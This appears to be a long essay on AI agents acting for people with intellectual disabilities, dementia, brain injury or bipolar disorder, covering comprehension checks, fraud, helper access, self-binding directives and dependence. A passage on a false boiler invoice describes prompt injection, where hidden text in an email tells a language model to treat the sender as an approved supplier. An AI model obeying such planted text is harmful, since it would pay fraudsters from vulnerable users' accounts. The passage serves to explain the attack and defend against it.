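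Public services often provide Easy Read documents for people with intellectual disabilities. *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?* lists their usual features as simple words, short sentences, large print, plenty of white space and pictures. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a systematic review, reports that guidelines differ on what is essential and that quality varies considerably. AI tools can now write Easy Read text, but according to *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability*, they have not yet been rigorously tested.

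A simplified text can be clear and still leave out something important. A benefit form might ask whether someone can cook a simple meal safely, and as often as they need to. If the agent shortens this to "Can you cook?", a man who once heated some soup and set off the smoke alarm may truthfully answer yes. A plain-language version should keep every condition that could change the answer, perhaps by asking about each one separately. It should also link each sentence to the original so that someone else can compare them.

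Comparison tables have a similar weakness, because they suit people who can scan them. A screen reader speaks a table of three trains, with their times, prices and changes, cell by cell, and a person with poor working memory may have forgotten the first price by the time they reach the third. In the study by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 11 of 15 participants preferred a short summary of agreements and differences, which suggests that an agent should say what differs before it gives the details. "Both trains get you there by noon. One is £12 cheaper, but you have to change" may be all a user needs. For someone with an intellectual disability, two options with a picture of each might work better still, though this is a guess.

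There seems to be no published study of how people with intellectual disabilities, aphasia, dementia or brain injuries get on with agents that act for them, so any account of this has to be a guess. The closest study is probably *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a longitudinal case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome. Large surveys don't fill the gap either, since only nine of the 1,735 people in the survey by Silverman and colleagues had an intellectual disability. *It's Complicated* (2026) suggests that, as a start, people who use AI communication aids could review their own logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they had kept over it. Many of them would need pictures or a helper to do so.

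### When people do not notice their own errors

The third obstacle is impaired self-awareness, or anosognosia. It is the hardest to work around because people who don't recognize an impairment have no reason to want help with it. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) report in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* that anosognosia affects 30% to 50% of people with a moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. It tends to improve in the first year but persists for many people.

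Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's dementia have impaired awareness vary widely. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* gives a range of 20% to 80%, and *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* gives 40% to 91%. The estimates depend on how severe the dementia is and how researchers measure awareness. Even in mild dementia, about 60% of people have some impairment of awareness, according to *The Association Between Impaired Awareness and Depression, Anxiety, and Apathy*. A diagnosis therefore doesn't show whether a particular person can check a particular result.

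A person may also know about a difficulty but not notice a mistake while making it, or the reverse. The man with the inbox might tell everyone that his memory is poor and still approve a reply with the wrong date. Or he might spot the wrong date and, a week later, insist that he never misses such things. Sigala and colleagues describe research in which people with brain injuries judged their performance accurately in the moment but later went back to their old beliefs about it. A prompt during the task would help him catch the wrong date. For his false confidence a week later, he would need a record of past mistakes that he has agreed to keep and look at.

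Laboratory results are less discouraging than the clinical ones. In *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness*, people with moderate to severe brain injuries did not get better at recognising repeated errors as the task went on. But in *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, people with brain injuries judged their own answers on a pattern-completion task about as accurately as healthy people did. Choosing a shape is much simpler than running an errand, so these people could still have trouble with a form. Even so, a brain injury alone is not enough reason to assume that someone can't check their agent's work.

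In *When minimal assistance is not enough*, Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues (2026) analysed videos of 40 older adults running real errands. Eight had Alzheimer's disease and 11 had mild cognitive impairment, a smaller decline that sometimes leads to dementia. Each person had $20 to plan a meal for guests, buy the food and cook it, while an occupational therapist helped as little as possible. Twenty-eight people, including 11 of the 21 with no diagnosis, made at least one critical error, meaning one that put the task or their safety at risk.

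Six people failed to notice their own mistakes a total of 12 times. Nine other times, someone didn't properly check the result against their original goal. One meal lacked so many key ingredients that it was inedible. These counts are small, but mistakes are easier to notice in a kitchen, where burning food smells, than on a web form, where a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

Alzheimer's disease can also leave people judging themselves by an outdated picture of their abilities, which researchers call a "petrified self". This is a particular danger with agents, because an agent that works from old forms and emails may also have an outdated picture of the user. If last year's form records that a woman can cook, and she sincerely says the same, the agent will take her answer as confirmation, although neither source reflects any change over the past year.

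The agent should therefore ask about recent events instead of abilities. "What did you eat yesterday, and who made it?" is easier to answer accurately than "Can you cook?" If she has agreed to let it look, it could mention that she had meals delivered on 26 days last month. The therapists in the errands study similarly began with light prompts such as "Do you have everything?" and became more explicit only when those failed. With 13 of the 40 people, they had to supply the answer, tell the person what to do or physically intervene.

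An agent helping with a benefits form should be slower to take over than a therapist standing next to a hot stove. If the woman still says she cooks, the agent should not change her answer without telling her, because it is her claim. It can suggest that she describe last week's meals on the form and let the benefits office decide.

### Why a "yes" is weak evidence

In one of the errands, a woman was about to leave for the shop when her caregiver asked whether she had her wallet. She said she didn't need it because she had money to spend. When the therapist asked whether she still had the $20, she searched her pockets and couldn't find it. Her first answer was confident and sounded sensible, and the problem became clear only when she searched.

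A user who says yes to "Shall I send it?" may understand and agree, or may be answering out of trust in the agent, politeness, impatience or habit. Psychologists call the tendency to agree regardless of the question acquiescence, and people who interview adults with intellectual disabilities have long had to guard against it. People usually say yes whether or not they understand, so a yes is weak evidence of understanding.

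An example with invented values shows how little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user understands what the agent is about to do. If *a* is the chance that someone who understands gives a certain response, and *b* is the chance that someone who doesn't understand gives it too, then after that response:

**Chance that the user understands = a / (a + b)**

| Response | Given by someone who understands (a) | Given by someone who doesn't (b) | Chance that the user understands |
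|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to "Shall I send it?" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Picks the right description out of three | 90% | 33% | 73% |
| Says in their own words what will happen | 80% | 5% | 94% |

The "yes" raises the chance by about one percentage point, while saying back what will happen raises it by 44 points. Doctors and nurses use this method, called teach-back, by asking patients to explain a treatment in their own words. It is promising for agents but needs testing with the people it is meant for.

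An agent can check whether a user understands a proposed action by asking about its consequences. If the agent has just said "I will tell your sister you are coming on Saturday", the user can repeat the sentence without taking it in. "Where will your sister expect you to be on Saturday?" is harder to answer by echoing. The proposal should stay on the screen, or be available to hear again, so that the question doesn't test the user's memory.

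Someone with aphasia may understand what an agent tells them but be unable to explain it. Suppose they can say it back only 20% of the time even when they understand. After a failed attempt, the chance that they understood is still about 46%, so the agent learns almost nothing from the failure. They could instead show what they understood by pointing to one of three pictures, and repeating this with different pictures would make a lucky guess less likely.

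The agent should treat a wrong answer as a sign that it explained badly, and explain again in a different way. If it blocked every action until the user answered correctly, it would be imposing a private version of the capacity tests that the UN Committee objects to. Users wouldn't want to answer questions about every newsletter, so the method suits only actions that are costly or hard to undo. The agent also has to judge the answers, and a language model might accept "the money thing" as an explanation of a benefit claim.

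A person who can say an answer back has shown that they understand it, but the answer may still be false. Someone who no longer cooks but believes they do could flawlessly explain an answer on the form that says they cook.

### The false invoice

Each of these obstacles makes fraud easier. A sighted reader might notice a blurred logo or an odd sender address on the man's false invoice for a boiler service, although good forgeries fool sighted people too. A blind reader may hear only the name the sender chose to display. Someone who struggles with the text may pick out the amount, the deadline and the threat to cut off the heating, the parts the fraudster most wants people to notice.

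The obvious check for the man is whether he remembers anyone coming to service the boiler. But he knows he forgets things, so not remembering a visit doesn't prove there wasn't one. A fraudster who says "you agreed to this on the phone" can exploit the same doubt. The man might also pay the invoice, then pay it again when a "reminder" arrives.

Fraudsters can aim their messages at the agent as well as the user. An email may contain text that a language model could mistake for an instruction, such as an order to treat the sender as an approved supplier. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Sighted readers can't see white text on a white background, but a screen reader may speak it, so a blind user might notice an instruction that a sighted user would miss. Wording that works on one person's agent may also work on everyone else's, so finding it is worth a criminal's time.

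An agent should treat everything in a message as information, never as an instruction. Only the user should be able to add a new payee. The user should give final approval in the bank's app or the phone's own security prompt, because a message or web page can imitate the agent's requests.

Comparing several models won't expose the fraud, because all nine descriptions would correctly identify the invoice as a £180 bill for a boiler service. The agent has to look for evidence outside the message. It can check whether the man has ever paid this company, whether his calendar shows a visit and who normally services the boiler. If he rents his flat, the landlord may be responsible for the boiler and would know who services it. Any call should go to a number from an earlier bill or an official register, since the number on the invoice probably belongs to the fraudster.

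The agent can tell the user what it found instead of asking "Pay £180?" It might say, "This company wants £180. You have never paid it before, and I can't find any visit in your calendar. I have not paid." If the user doesn't answer, the money stays in their account. Some first bills from unfamiliar companies will be real, and a new dentist may have to wait a few days for payment. That delay is acceptable because a late payment is usually much easier to put right than a payment to a criminal.

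## Who else can check the agent, and what limits that power?

A user who can't tell whether the agent has made a mistake may want someone else to check. The man's sister could see the false invoice on her own phone and tell him that nobody has serviced his boiler. But she needs access to his mail or payments for that, which may also let her read his hospital letters, see what he spends and perhaps block his payments. Each person who checks the agent gains some power over the user, who needs ways to limit it.

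### Choosing how much a helper can do

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has started to look at how websites and apps could involve a helper. Its *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) include a draft on supported decision-making online. W3C's *For Review* (2026) announced the draft on 5 February and asked readers to suggest further research and user needs. A task force wrote this early draft, which offers design ideas but no test results. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it.

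In the draft, the user chooses a helper and decides how much that helper can do. At the lowest level, the helper can only view what happens and receive alerts about risky activity. Other helpers can give advice or cancel a decision, and some must approve a decision before it goes ahead. The task force left out parental controls because they typically don't support the dignity and autonomy of disabled adults.

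Users can also keep topics private. The draft's example is someone who wants help with grocery shopping but doesn't want the helper to know about cigarettes. If the cigarettes are on the same receipt as the bread, an agent that hides the item but shows the total gives the secret away. Fraudsters could also tell a victim to mark a payment to them as private. A small weekly allowance that nobody else sees, say £30, would keep the cigarettes private without hiding a £3,000 transfer.

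The draft warns websites not to assume that helpers are honest. A helper may pressure someone into buying presents and feel justified, and the draft suggests that an elderly man buying perfume for his aide could be a sign of this. It proposes regularly checking that the user still wants the help and is not under pressure. The website could also message the user whenever a transaction goes through or the helper blocks it, and ask them to confirm that they agree. If a website can't do this, the draft says it may be better not to offer the feature.

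A helper who is holding the user's phone can easily defeat such checks. Undue influence can also lead someone to say sincerely that they want the help. Someone other than the helper therefore has to ask the user whether they want it, when the helper isn't in the room.

### An agent caught between two people

Pat, who has memory problems, tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off. Her agent interrupts to say that she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign in the same week.

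This scene is one of the storyboards that Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed to older Americans and their families for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*. They held hour-long sessions with 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and with nine pairs of a person with memory problems and a relative caring for them. Most participants came from senior centres in poorer neighbourhoods.

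Many of the healthy participants didn't want an agent yet, and some worried that accepting one would make dementia more likely. If their cognition ever declined, they wanted an agent that already knew them well, but it could learn their habits only if they started using it before that. While they were still healthy, they wanted it to stay in the background and follow their instructions.

Participants with memory problems were more willing to have an agent now. Some hoped it would speak up for them once they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman wanted to include it in her legal papers so that it could help carry out her wishes for her last days. Another participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to find a new lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an agent could object on the friend's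 behalf, and the son could be angry with the agent instead of with his mother.

People also feared the agent would inform on them. One woman imagined her children asking it about her driving and said it could "rat you out". Caregivers worried it might report them to the police. They wanted the agent to hide their relative's decline from other people but not from caregivers themselves, and several wanted the final say over what it did.

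An agent can't both keep Pat's driving secret and warn her son about it. Chang and colleagues point out that its behaviour may depend on whom it works for, but leave open what it should do if the older person wants an advocate and the caregiver wants control. A sensible starting point is for the agent to work for Pat, who decides in advance what it may tell her son and when. She might agree to a warning after two dangerous incidents in a week. Without such a rule, the agent could raise its concern with her privately before saying anything in front of him.

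None of the participants used a working agent, so their answers show what they hoped for and feared, not how they would behave. The pairs also took part together, which may have discouraged people from saying they distrusted their caregiver. Only one participant had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems of their own, so a relative who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes may also have trouble doing so.

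### Who watches people with power over money

Families already give each other authority over money and care. In England and Wales, an adult who has mental capacity can make a lasting power of attorney, a document that names people, called attorneys, to make decisions for them. The person making it, called the donor, can name more than one attorney, require them to act together and restrict what they may do. If someone loses capacity without having made one, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy.

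Deputies have to send a yearly report on their decisions and the person's money to the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises them. Attorneys don't routinely do so, and the office mainly investigates them when somebody raises a concern. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measure | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Powers of attorney on the register | 10,620,245 |
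| Concerns raised with the office | 13,183 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,982 |
| Investigations that led to Court of Protection action | 13% |
| Average time to finish an investigation | 198 working days (target: 70) |

That is about one concern for every 800 registered powers, but it doesn't measure how common abuse is. Many attorneys have not yet had to act, some concerns prove unfounded, and victims may not know anything is wrong. The office took no further action after 82% of investigations, because its involvement had resolved the problem or it found no evidence for the concern.

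In one case from the report, a local authority suspected that attorneys were neglecting a donor and giving away the donor's money. The attorneys failed to provide accounts, so the office got records from financial institutions, which showed that the donor was in debt. The office concluded that the attorneys had probably misused the money and neglected the donor, who had suffered serious injuries. The court cancelled both powers of attorney.

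In another case, a care home served an eviction notice because of unpaid fees. The attorneys had found it overwhelming to decide whether to sell the donor's home, but they had not taken any money. They settled the debt with help from the office and the local authority. In both cases, an organisation outside the family had noticed a problem. The man with the inbox lives alone, so he may have no care home or social worker to notice if his sister and his agent are mismanaging his money.

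The United States has a narrower arrangement, in which the Social Security Administration can appoint a representative payee to receive and spend benefits on behalf of someone it considers unable to manage them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in the 2024 financial year. Just over half of those people were children, and family members served as payees for more than 85% of all 7.7 million.

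A payee controls these benefits but not the person's other money. Payees must spend the benefits on the person's needs, save what is left and keep records. Adults can name up to three preferred payees in advance, and can appeal against the choice of payee or against having one. The agency checks whether applicants have a criminal record or have misused benefits before. With some exceptions, it bars the beneficiary's creditors from becoming payees. Payees who misuse benefits must repay them and can go to prison if convicted.

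Many payees have to account for the money in writing each year. The Social Security Administration interviews them face to face if it finds their answers unacceptable and can't resolve the problem any other way. Independent advocacy organisations also visit certain payees, generally every three or four years, and may talk to the beneficiary. But most payees don't have to be trained, and some, including spouses and custodial parents, are exempt from the annual accounts. This exemption spares honest families paperwork but removes a check on some of the people with the easiest access to the money.

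Deputies and payees can make decisions for someone who disagrees. This is substitute decision-making, which the UN Committee wants states to abolish. The checks in these arrangements can still be useful to people who keep the authority to decide for themselves.

### Sharing an agent with a supporter

If the man's sister signs in with his password, the bank and the agent can't distinguish her instructions from his. She should have her own login, with the level of access he has chosen, and the record should show which of them gave each instruction. Other safeguards can limit both her power and the agent's:

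| Safeguard | For his sister | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | She sees bills above £50 but no other mail. | It pays companies he has paid before, but nobody new. |
| Regular accounts | He gets a monthly list of what she has approved, blocked or changed. | He compares its payments with the bank's own list. |
| Outside review | A friend asks him, alone, whether he still wants her help. | The friend asks whether he still wants the agent. |
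| Removal | He can end her access at once. | He can stop it at once. |

The outside review may be the most useful of these, since both English cases came to light through outsiders. The South Australian pilot similarly gave each person a monitor as well as a supporter. The friend could do the review with monthly totals and a private conversation twice a year, without reading the man's mail. People with no suitable friend could ask an advocacy organisation. A second AI model could compare the lists more often, but if his sister set it up, the man might not feel free to tell it he was afraid of her. Training could help her notice when she is steering him, but it would not help anyone else find out if she stopped caring whether she did.

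His sister and the agent may also each assume the other has checked the invoice, so they need separate jobs. The agent can look for earlier payments to the company, and his sister can ring the landlord about the boiler.

Changes that reduce a helper's power should take effect immediately, while changes that increase it should wait a few days and trigger a message to the friend. Suppose a new acquaintance persuades the man to replace his sister as his helper. Her access ends at once, but the acquaintance gets none for a week, which gives the friend time to ring the man.

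### Rules from an earlier self

The man can dismiss his sister whenever he likes, but some people want a helper they can't dismiss during a crisis. A person writes a self-binding directive while well, asking clinicians to treat them in a future mental health crisis even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without sailing to his death.

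A person can write an ordinary advance directive alone. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that both the person and a representative of the treatment team sign a self-binding directive. The person can't revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for.

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. The user and a psychiatrist, often with a relative, write down the early signs of a crisis and the treatment the user would want. The psychiatrist points out anything the hospital couldn't do. If the signs appear and the user refuses care, it can go ahead only if a court authorises it. Afterwards, everyone can review what happened and revise the directive.

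van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven users, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Many said the directives gave users more say and allowed earlier treatment. A directive could even make compulsory care unnecessary by reminding someone what they had wanted when well.

But the directives often failed on practical points. One nurse practitioner said a court was supposed to authorise care within three days but hadn't. Another directive reached the ward a week after the patient. One user's sister warned the treatment team that the user was becoming ill, but the team had seen her the day before and thought she was fine. Within weeks it was clear the sister had been right. These interviews probably give a favourable picture, because the users all had directives and very few Dutch patients make one.

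In a larger British survey in 2017, 77% of 932 people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, also thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

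The response rate was only 5.6%, and the question's opening statement that some people thought such a statement was a good idea may have encouraged agreement. The survey's first report, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services and experience of compulsory treatment. People who distrust their services may therefore be less willing to bind themselves.

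There is less evidence about results. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which such documents reduced detentions by up to 25%. But these documents record preferences and don't commit people to treatment they later refuse, so the finding is only weak evidence about the effects of binding commitments. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that researchers from four institutions had reviewed the arguments, interviewed those affected, and concluded that the benefits of self-binding outweighed the risks.

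Critics object that an earlier self has no right to overrule the present one. Someone who refuses treatment today may have changed their mind, learned something new or signed the directive under pressure. The UN Committee also rejects the idea that impaired decision-making can justify treatment against a person's will. Supporters reply that a refusal during mania is often a symptom rather than a change of mind, and that ignoring the directive also overrules the person.

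The reply is much more convincing when the person recovers. Someone with bipolar disorder can look back after an episode and decide whether to keep, change or revoke the directive, but a woman with advancing dementia may never be able to make that judgement. If she wrote at 65 that she would never want to live with her daughter, and at 80 she is happiest there, she can't later tell anyone which preference should count. The evidence from bipolar disorder is therefore a poor reason to bind people with dementia to their old instructions.

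Swiss law is more flexible. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors there may set aside an advance directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. This protects people who have changed their minds, but it may leave little protection for patients who wrote a directive because they expected to refuse treatment.

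### A spending limit before a manic episode

People in a manic episode sometimes spend far more than they can afford. The W3C draft suggests that spending limits could help someone with bipolar disorder, who may want autonomy most of the time and more support during an episode. It notes that people are unlikely to set up such a system while manic, so they have to do it beforehand.

Suppose a woman, while she is well, sets a spending limit of £400 a week, not counting rent, food, bills and medicine. She can lower the limit immediately, but raising or removing it takes 28 days. Three months later she becomes manic, and at two in the morning she tells her agent to buy a £3,000 piano. The agent replies that the piano is above the limit she set in March, shows her the note she wrote explaining the limit, and tells her the earliest date she can raise it. It doesn't pretend that the payment failed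 for a technical reason.

The notice period determines how much the limit protects her. If the episode lasts six weeks and she asks to remove the limit on the first day, this is what happens:

| Notice needed to remove the limit | Most she can spend while it lasts | Time left in the episode without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 6 weeks |
| 1 week | £400 | 5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | £1,600 | 2 weeks |
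| 6 weeks | £2,400 | None |

A long notice period is also a nuisance when she is well and wants to buy a car. She could arrange for the wait to end early if she and a friend both ask. The friend couldn't spend the money, lower the limit or make the wait longer. This arrangement is an exception to the rule that users can end a helper's power at once, so she should be able to choose it only while she is well, and it should expire after six months unless she renews it.

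A limit that always applies is less convenient than one that applies only when the agent detects signs of mania, such as many messages sent at night. But it avoids any need for a diagnosis, and nobody has to tell her that her happiness looks like a symptom. The Dutch users and clinicians found it hard to tell ordinary excitement from the start of an episode, and an agent might mistake her excitement about a new job or baby for illness.

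Her bank has to enforce the limit too, or she can buy the piano with her card. Even then, she may be able to borrow from a lender that doesn't know about the limit. Because no court has ordered a private arrangement like this, the bank would need a clear agreement with her before it refused her access to her own money.

The limit still overrides what she wants at the time, but delaying a purchase is far less intrusive than forcing someone to take medication, and she keeps the money. If she chose the limit herself, it is therefore easier to justify than a directive about treatment. Some people with bipolar disorder trust their judgement when they are unwell, so a company shouldn't apply such limits to everyone with the diagnosis.

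### The company's own interests

The company that runs an agent may earn commission on what the agent recommends, and if users pay by subscription, the company has a reason to make the agent hard to leave. Yet most participants in the storyboard study found it hard to imagine an agent having ulterior motives.

The rules for American payees are strict about such conflicts. They generally bar creditors from serving as payees, and they prohibit most payees from charging for their services. Guardians can charge if a court allows it, and certain organisations can with written approval. A company that took commission on a user's purchases would fit poorly with these rules. It could disclose each commission, but that would be least useful to people who have trouble weighing it against the price. An agent that takes no commission would be safer for them.

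The man can hide his answers about washing and using the toilet from his sister, but the agent still has to read them to fill in the form, and the company may see them if they pass through its computers. W3C warns that companies can store and sell personal information, and that thieves can steal it. It also cites research finding that online fraudsters were more likely to target older people and people with cognitive impairments, who lost more than average. A record of which messages persuade the man to pay would be useful to a fraudster.

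He can reduce the risk by giving the agent the form and a few chosen letters instead of his whole mailbox. The company should delete them when the job is done and not use them for advertising or to train its models. Chang and colleagues mention an argument by Aguirre and colleagues that people will share more with an agent that is loyal to them, which lets it do more for them. That gives companies a commercial reason to build agents that are loyal, but also ones that only seem loyal.

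Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers a system only if it has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Act's provisions on fines followed in August 2025. Most companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

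An agent that used a confused man's poor memory to sell him the same costly insurance three times could well break this rule. An agent that steered him to a train ticket costing £4 more probably would not, even if it did so every week for years, because the harm each time is small. Regulators could consider the total, but the man would first have to notice the pattern, which he couldn't see from any single purchase.

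The Act also puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so its ban would not stop a relative from using the man's agent to exploit him. Protection would have to come from other laws, such as those against fraud. The ban covers systems that companies offer or use in the EU, so someone in Britain would have to rely mainly on British law.

### Five parties to one benefit form

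The man's benefit form has 32 questions and is due on Friday. He wants his sister's help with the nine about cooking, shopping and getting around, but he doesn't want her to read about his bathroom or his medication. On Monday he chooses who may see what:

| | What they see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Everything, including the others' comments | Change any answer, approve the form, remove anyone |
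| His sister | The nine answers he has chosen | Comment and suggest changes |
| The agent | This year's form, last year's and the letters he selects | Draft answers, ask questions, submit once he approves |
| His friend | The deadline, and whether the office has received the form | Speak to him privately, report a concern |
| The company | What the agent needs to read | Process it for this task, then delete it |

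Suppose the agent asks its user about last week's meals, and he says he cooks. His sister comments that he lives on toast and her leftovers. The agent should show him her comment beside his answer, and it must not send the comment to the benefits office without telling him.

If he still says he cooks, his answer goes on the form. This could cost him money, and his sister may be right. She can ask him to talk it over with the friend or a benefits adviser, and she can refuse to sign anything she believes is false. The agent should keep a note of the disagreement where he can see it, so he can ask about correcting the form if he changes his mind.

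He might instead have chosen the W3C draft's strictest level, which requires his sister to approve the form. She could then block the claim just by not answering, so her power to block it should end at noon on Thursday, after which his approval is enough. Her silence should still block a payment to a stranger.

If his sister has legal authority to make the claim for him, she may be able to sign it despite his objection, but he should still see the answers and have his disagreement recorded. The friend should also know that he disagrees, and could help him challenge her decision.

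They may also disagree about what she can see. If she asks for the bathroom answers because she is worried about him, he can say no without giving a reason. The agent shouldn't reveal his answers indirectly, for instance by asking her whether he needs a shower rail. He can withdraw the nine answers he has shared, but he can't make her forget them, so the agent should ask him what to share before she opens the form.

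## Does handing tasks over make people dependent?

If the agent gets the man's benefit form in on time this year, he will probably want it to do next year's as well. His sister may be relieved, or she may worry that he is becoming dependent on it, much as some older people feared that an agent would bring on dementia. People use the word "dependent" for at least four different things:

- Needing an aid: he meets deadlines with the agent and misses them without it.
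- Losing a skill: he could once fill in a form slowly, but after three years of delegating he no longer can.
- Losing the confidence or the wish to decide: he could still choose whether to go to a party, but he would rather the agent chose.
- Being exposed: the agent breaks down, changes or doubles in price in the week the form is due.

Dependence and loss of skill don't always go together. Someone who has worn glasses since childhood needs them but hasn't lost any skill by wearing them. A driver who never learned to read a map can't lose that ability by using satellite navigation, but is still stuck when it fails.

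### What happened when the pagers went back

The NeuroPage service sent reminders to a pager, a small radio receiver that bleeped and showed a message. Office staff entered the reminders, so the wearer only had to read them. Wilson, Emslie and colleagues tested it with 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a head injury or a stroke (*Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, 2001). One group had the pager for seven weeks and then gave it back, while the other waited seven weeks before getting it. With the pager, more than 80% of those who finished the trial did significantly better at everyday tasks such as taking medication and keeping appointments.

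*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gave separate figures for the 63 people with head injuries. The table shows the share of their chosen tasks they completed.

| Group | At the start | End of first seven weeks | End of second seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47% | 72%, with the pager | 67%, after returning it |
| Waiting list first | 48% | 49%, still waiting | 74%, with the pager |

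People who had returned their pagers kept most of the improvement, perhaps because the reminders had helped them form habits. According to *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008), the 36 people with strokes also did better with the pager but afterwards fell back to where they had started. They were older than the head-injury group, had been injured more recently and had poorer executive function. Within the head-injury group, too, people with poorer executive function kept less of the benefit. Temporary help may therefore be enough for some people, but it is least likely to be enough for those with the most trouble planning and monitoring what they do.

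On average, neither group ended up worse than before it had the pager, although one might expect a decline if reminders weakened memory. But seven weeks is a short time, and a person with a pager still has to take the pill or post the letter. An agent that does the whole task doesn't give them that practice.

### A pager given up for the sake of independence

*Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2008) describes R.P., a woman who had a brain haemorrhage at 42. Her general intelligence and memory were average. She knew what she had to do and wanted to do it, but she often failed to start or became absorbed in something else. In one test, she had 15 minutes to work on five simple jobs. She could explain the instructions correctly before and after the test, but she attempted only two of the jobs.

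R.P. used a pager for about five years. Hoping to make her more independent, she and her husband then replaced it with an electronic organiser that she programmed herself. It helped at first, but she gradually stopped using it. When the researchers saw her again, ten years after their first study, the couple estimated that she took five hours to get ready in the morning. Her test scores had hardly changed, so the difficulty probably came from losing an aid that worked rather than from a worsening brain injury.

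The researchers gave her a pager again, with 14 messages a day. She got ready about an hour faster in the morning and 37 minutes faster in the evening, and took all her medication without her husband prompting her. A paper checklist helped much less. When they took the pager away for a week, her old difficulties returned immediately. Six months after the study she was still using it, and the couple could accept invitations for the morning again.

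Her husband recorded most of these results and knew when she had the pager. Grafman (2008), in *Paging equals functionality*, asked whether the husband could have biased them and called for larger studies in more controlled settings. The case is still a useful warning about what "independence" means. For R.P., it had come to mean programming her own reminders, which is hard for someone who has trouble acting on her intentions. The pager made her more independent of her husband, and both preferred it to nagging.

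### Apps that need their users to remember them

Phones have largely replaced pagers, but most reminder apps expect people to enter the reminders themselves. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 147 people with memory problems. Those using prompting devices scored 1.27 standard deviations higher than those given usual care or a paper diary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a device did better than about 90% of those without one. This is a very large effect, but the sample was small.

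Jamieson and colleagues' own pilot was less encouraging. They randomly assigned 29 people with brain injuries to Google Calendar or ApplTree, an app that asks users whether they need to set any reminders and breaks setting one into small steps. Nineteen people finished the study, and 14 used their app in each of the three follow-up weeks. Those who finished scored an average of 60% on everyday memory tasks both before they had the app and with it.

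The pilot was meant to test whether a full trial was practical, and it was too small to rule out a benefit. On the diary of intended tasks, which was one part of the score, the ApplTree group rose from 80% to 93% while the Google Calendar group stayed at 93%. Nearly everyone who attended the training session learned to set a reminder, but people with brain injuries often forget to enter reminders or don't realise they need to.

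An agent that reads the man's mail could enter the deadlines for him, as the NeuroPage staff did for their clients. This would remove one of the main obstacles to using reminders. He would then depend on the agent to notice a deadline as well as to remind him of it.

### Prompts for people with dementia

Evidence on dementia is thinner. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* notes that a 2017 Cochrane review of assistive technology for memory in dementia found no eligible studies. The program used voice assistants and was tested in a pilot randomised trial of people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. After 12 weeks, those in the program reported using more memory strategies than the control group, which doesn't show that they remembered more. *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*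 (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory pilot in which ten people with similar diagnoses completed more tasks with a reminder app than without it.

*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments with tablet prompts in people's homes. In the first, 11 people followed prompts for simple actions such as drinking water. Spoken instructions helped more than symbolic sounds or silence, while using text, an icon or a photograph made little difference. Carers rated 74% to 81% of prompts as useful for people with mild to moderate dementia, but 37% for those with severe dementia.

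Nine of the same people then washed their hands and made a sandwich, following one, three or seven prompts. With only one prompt, carers more often had to tell them what to do. Seven prompts made some people more thorough but held others up, including a woman who wanted to rinse her hands before the tablet prompted her.

In the last experiment, 17 people did a six-step colouring task. They chose the right colour 79% of the time, but they started the task without help in only 43% of sessions according to video recordings, or 63% according to their carers. The prompts were better at keeping people going than at getting them started, so someone who lived alone might never start the task.

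Like most research on technology for executive difficulties, nearly all these trials were about remembering to do something or following known steps. None tested what happens to people who let a device plan a house move or judge whether a bill is genuine.

### Choosing between memory and a reminder

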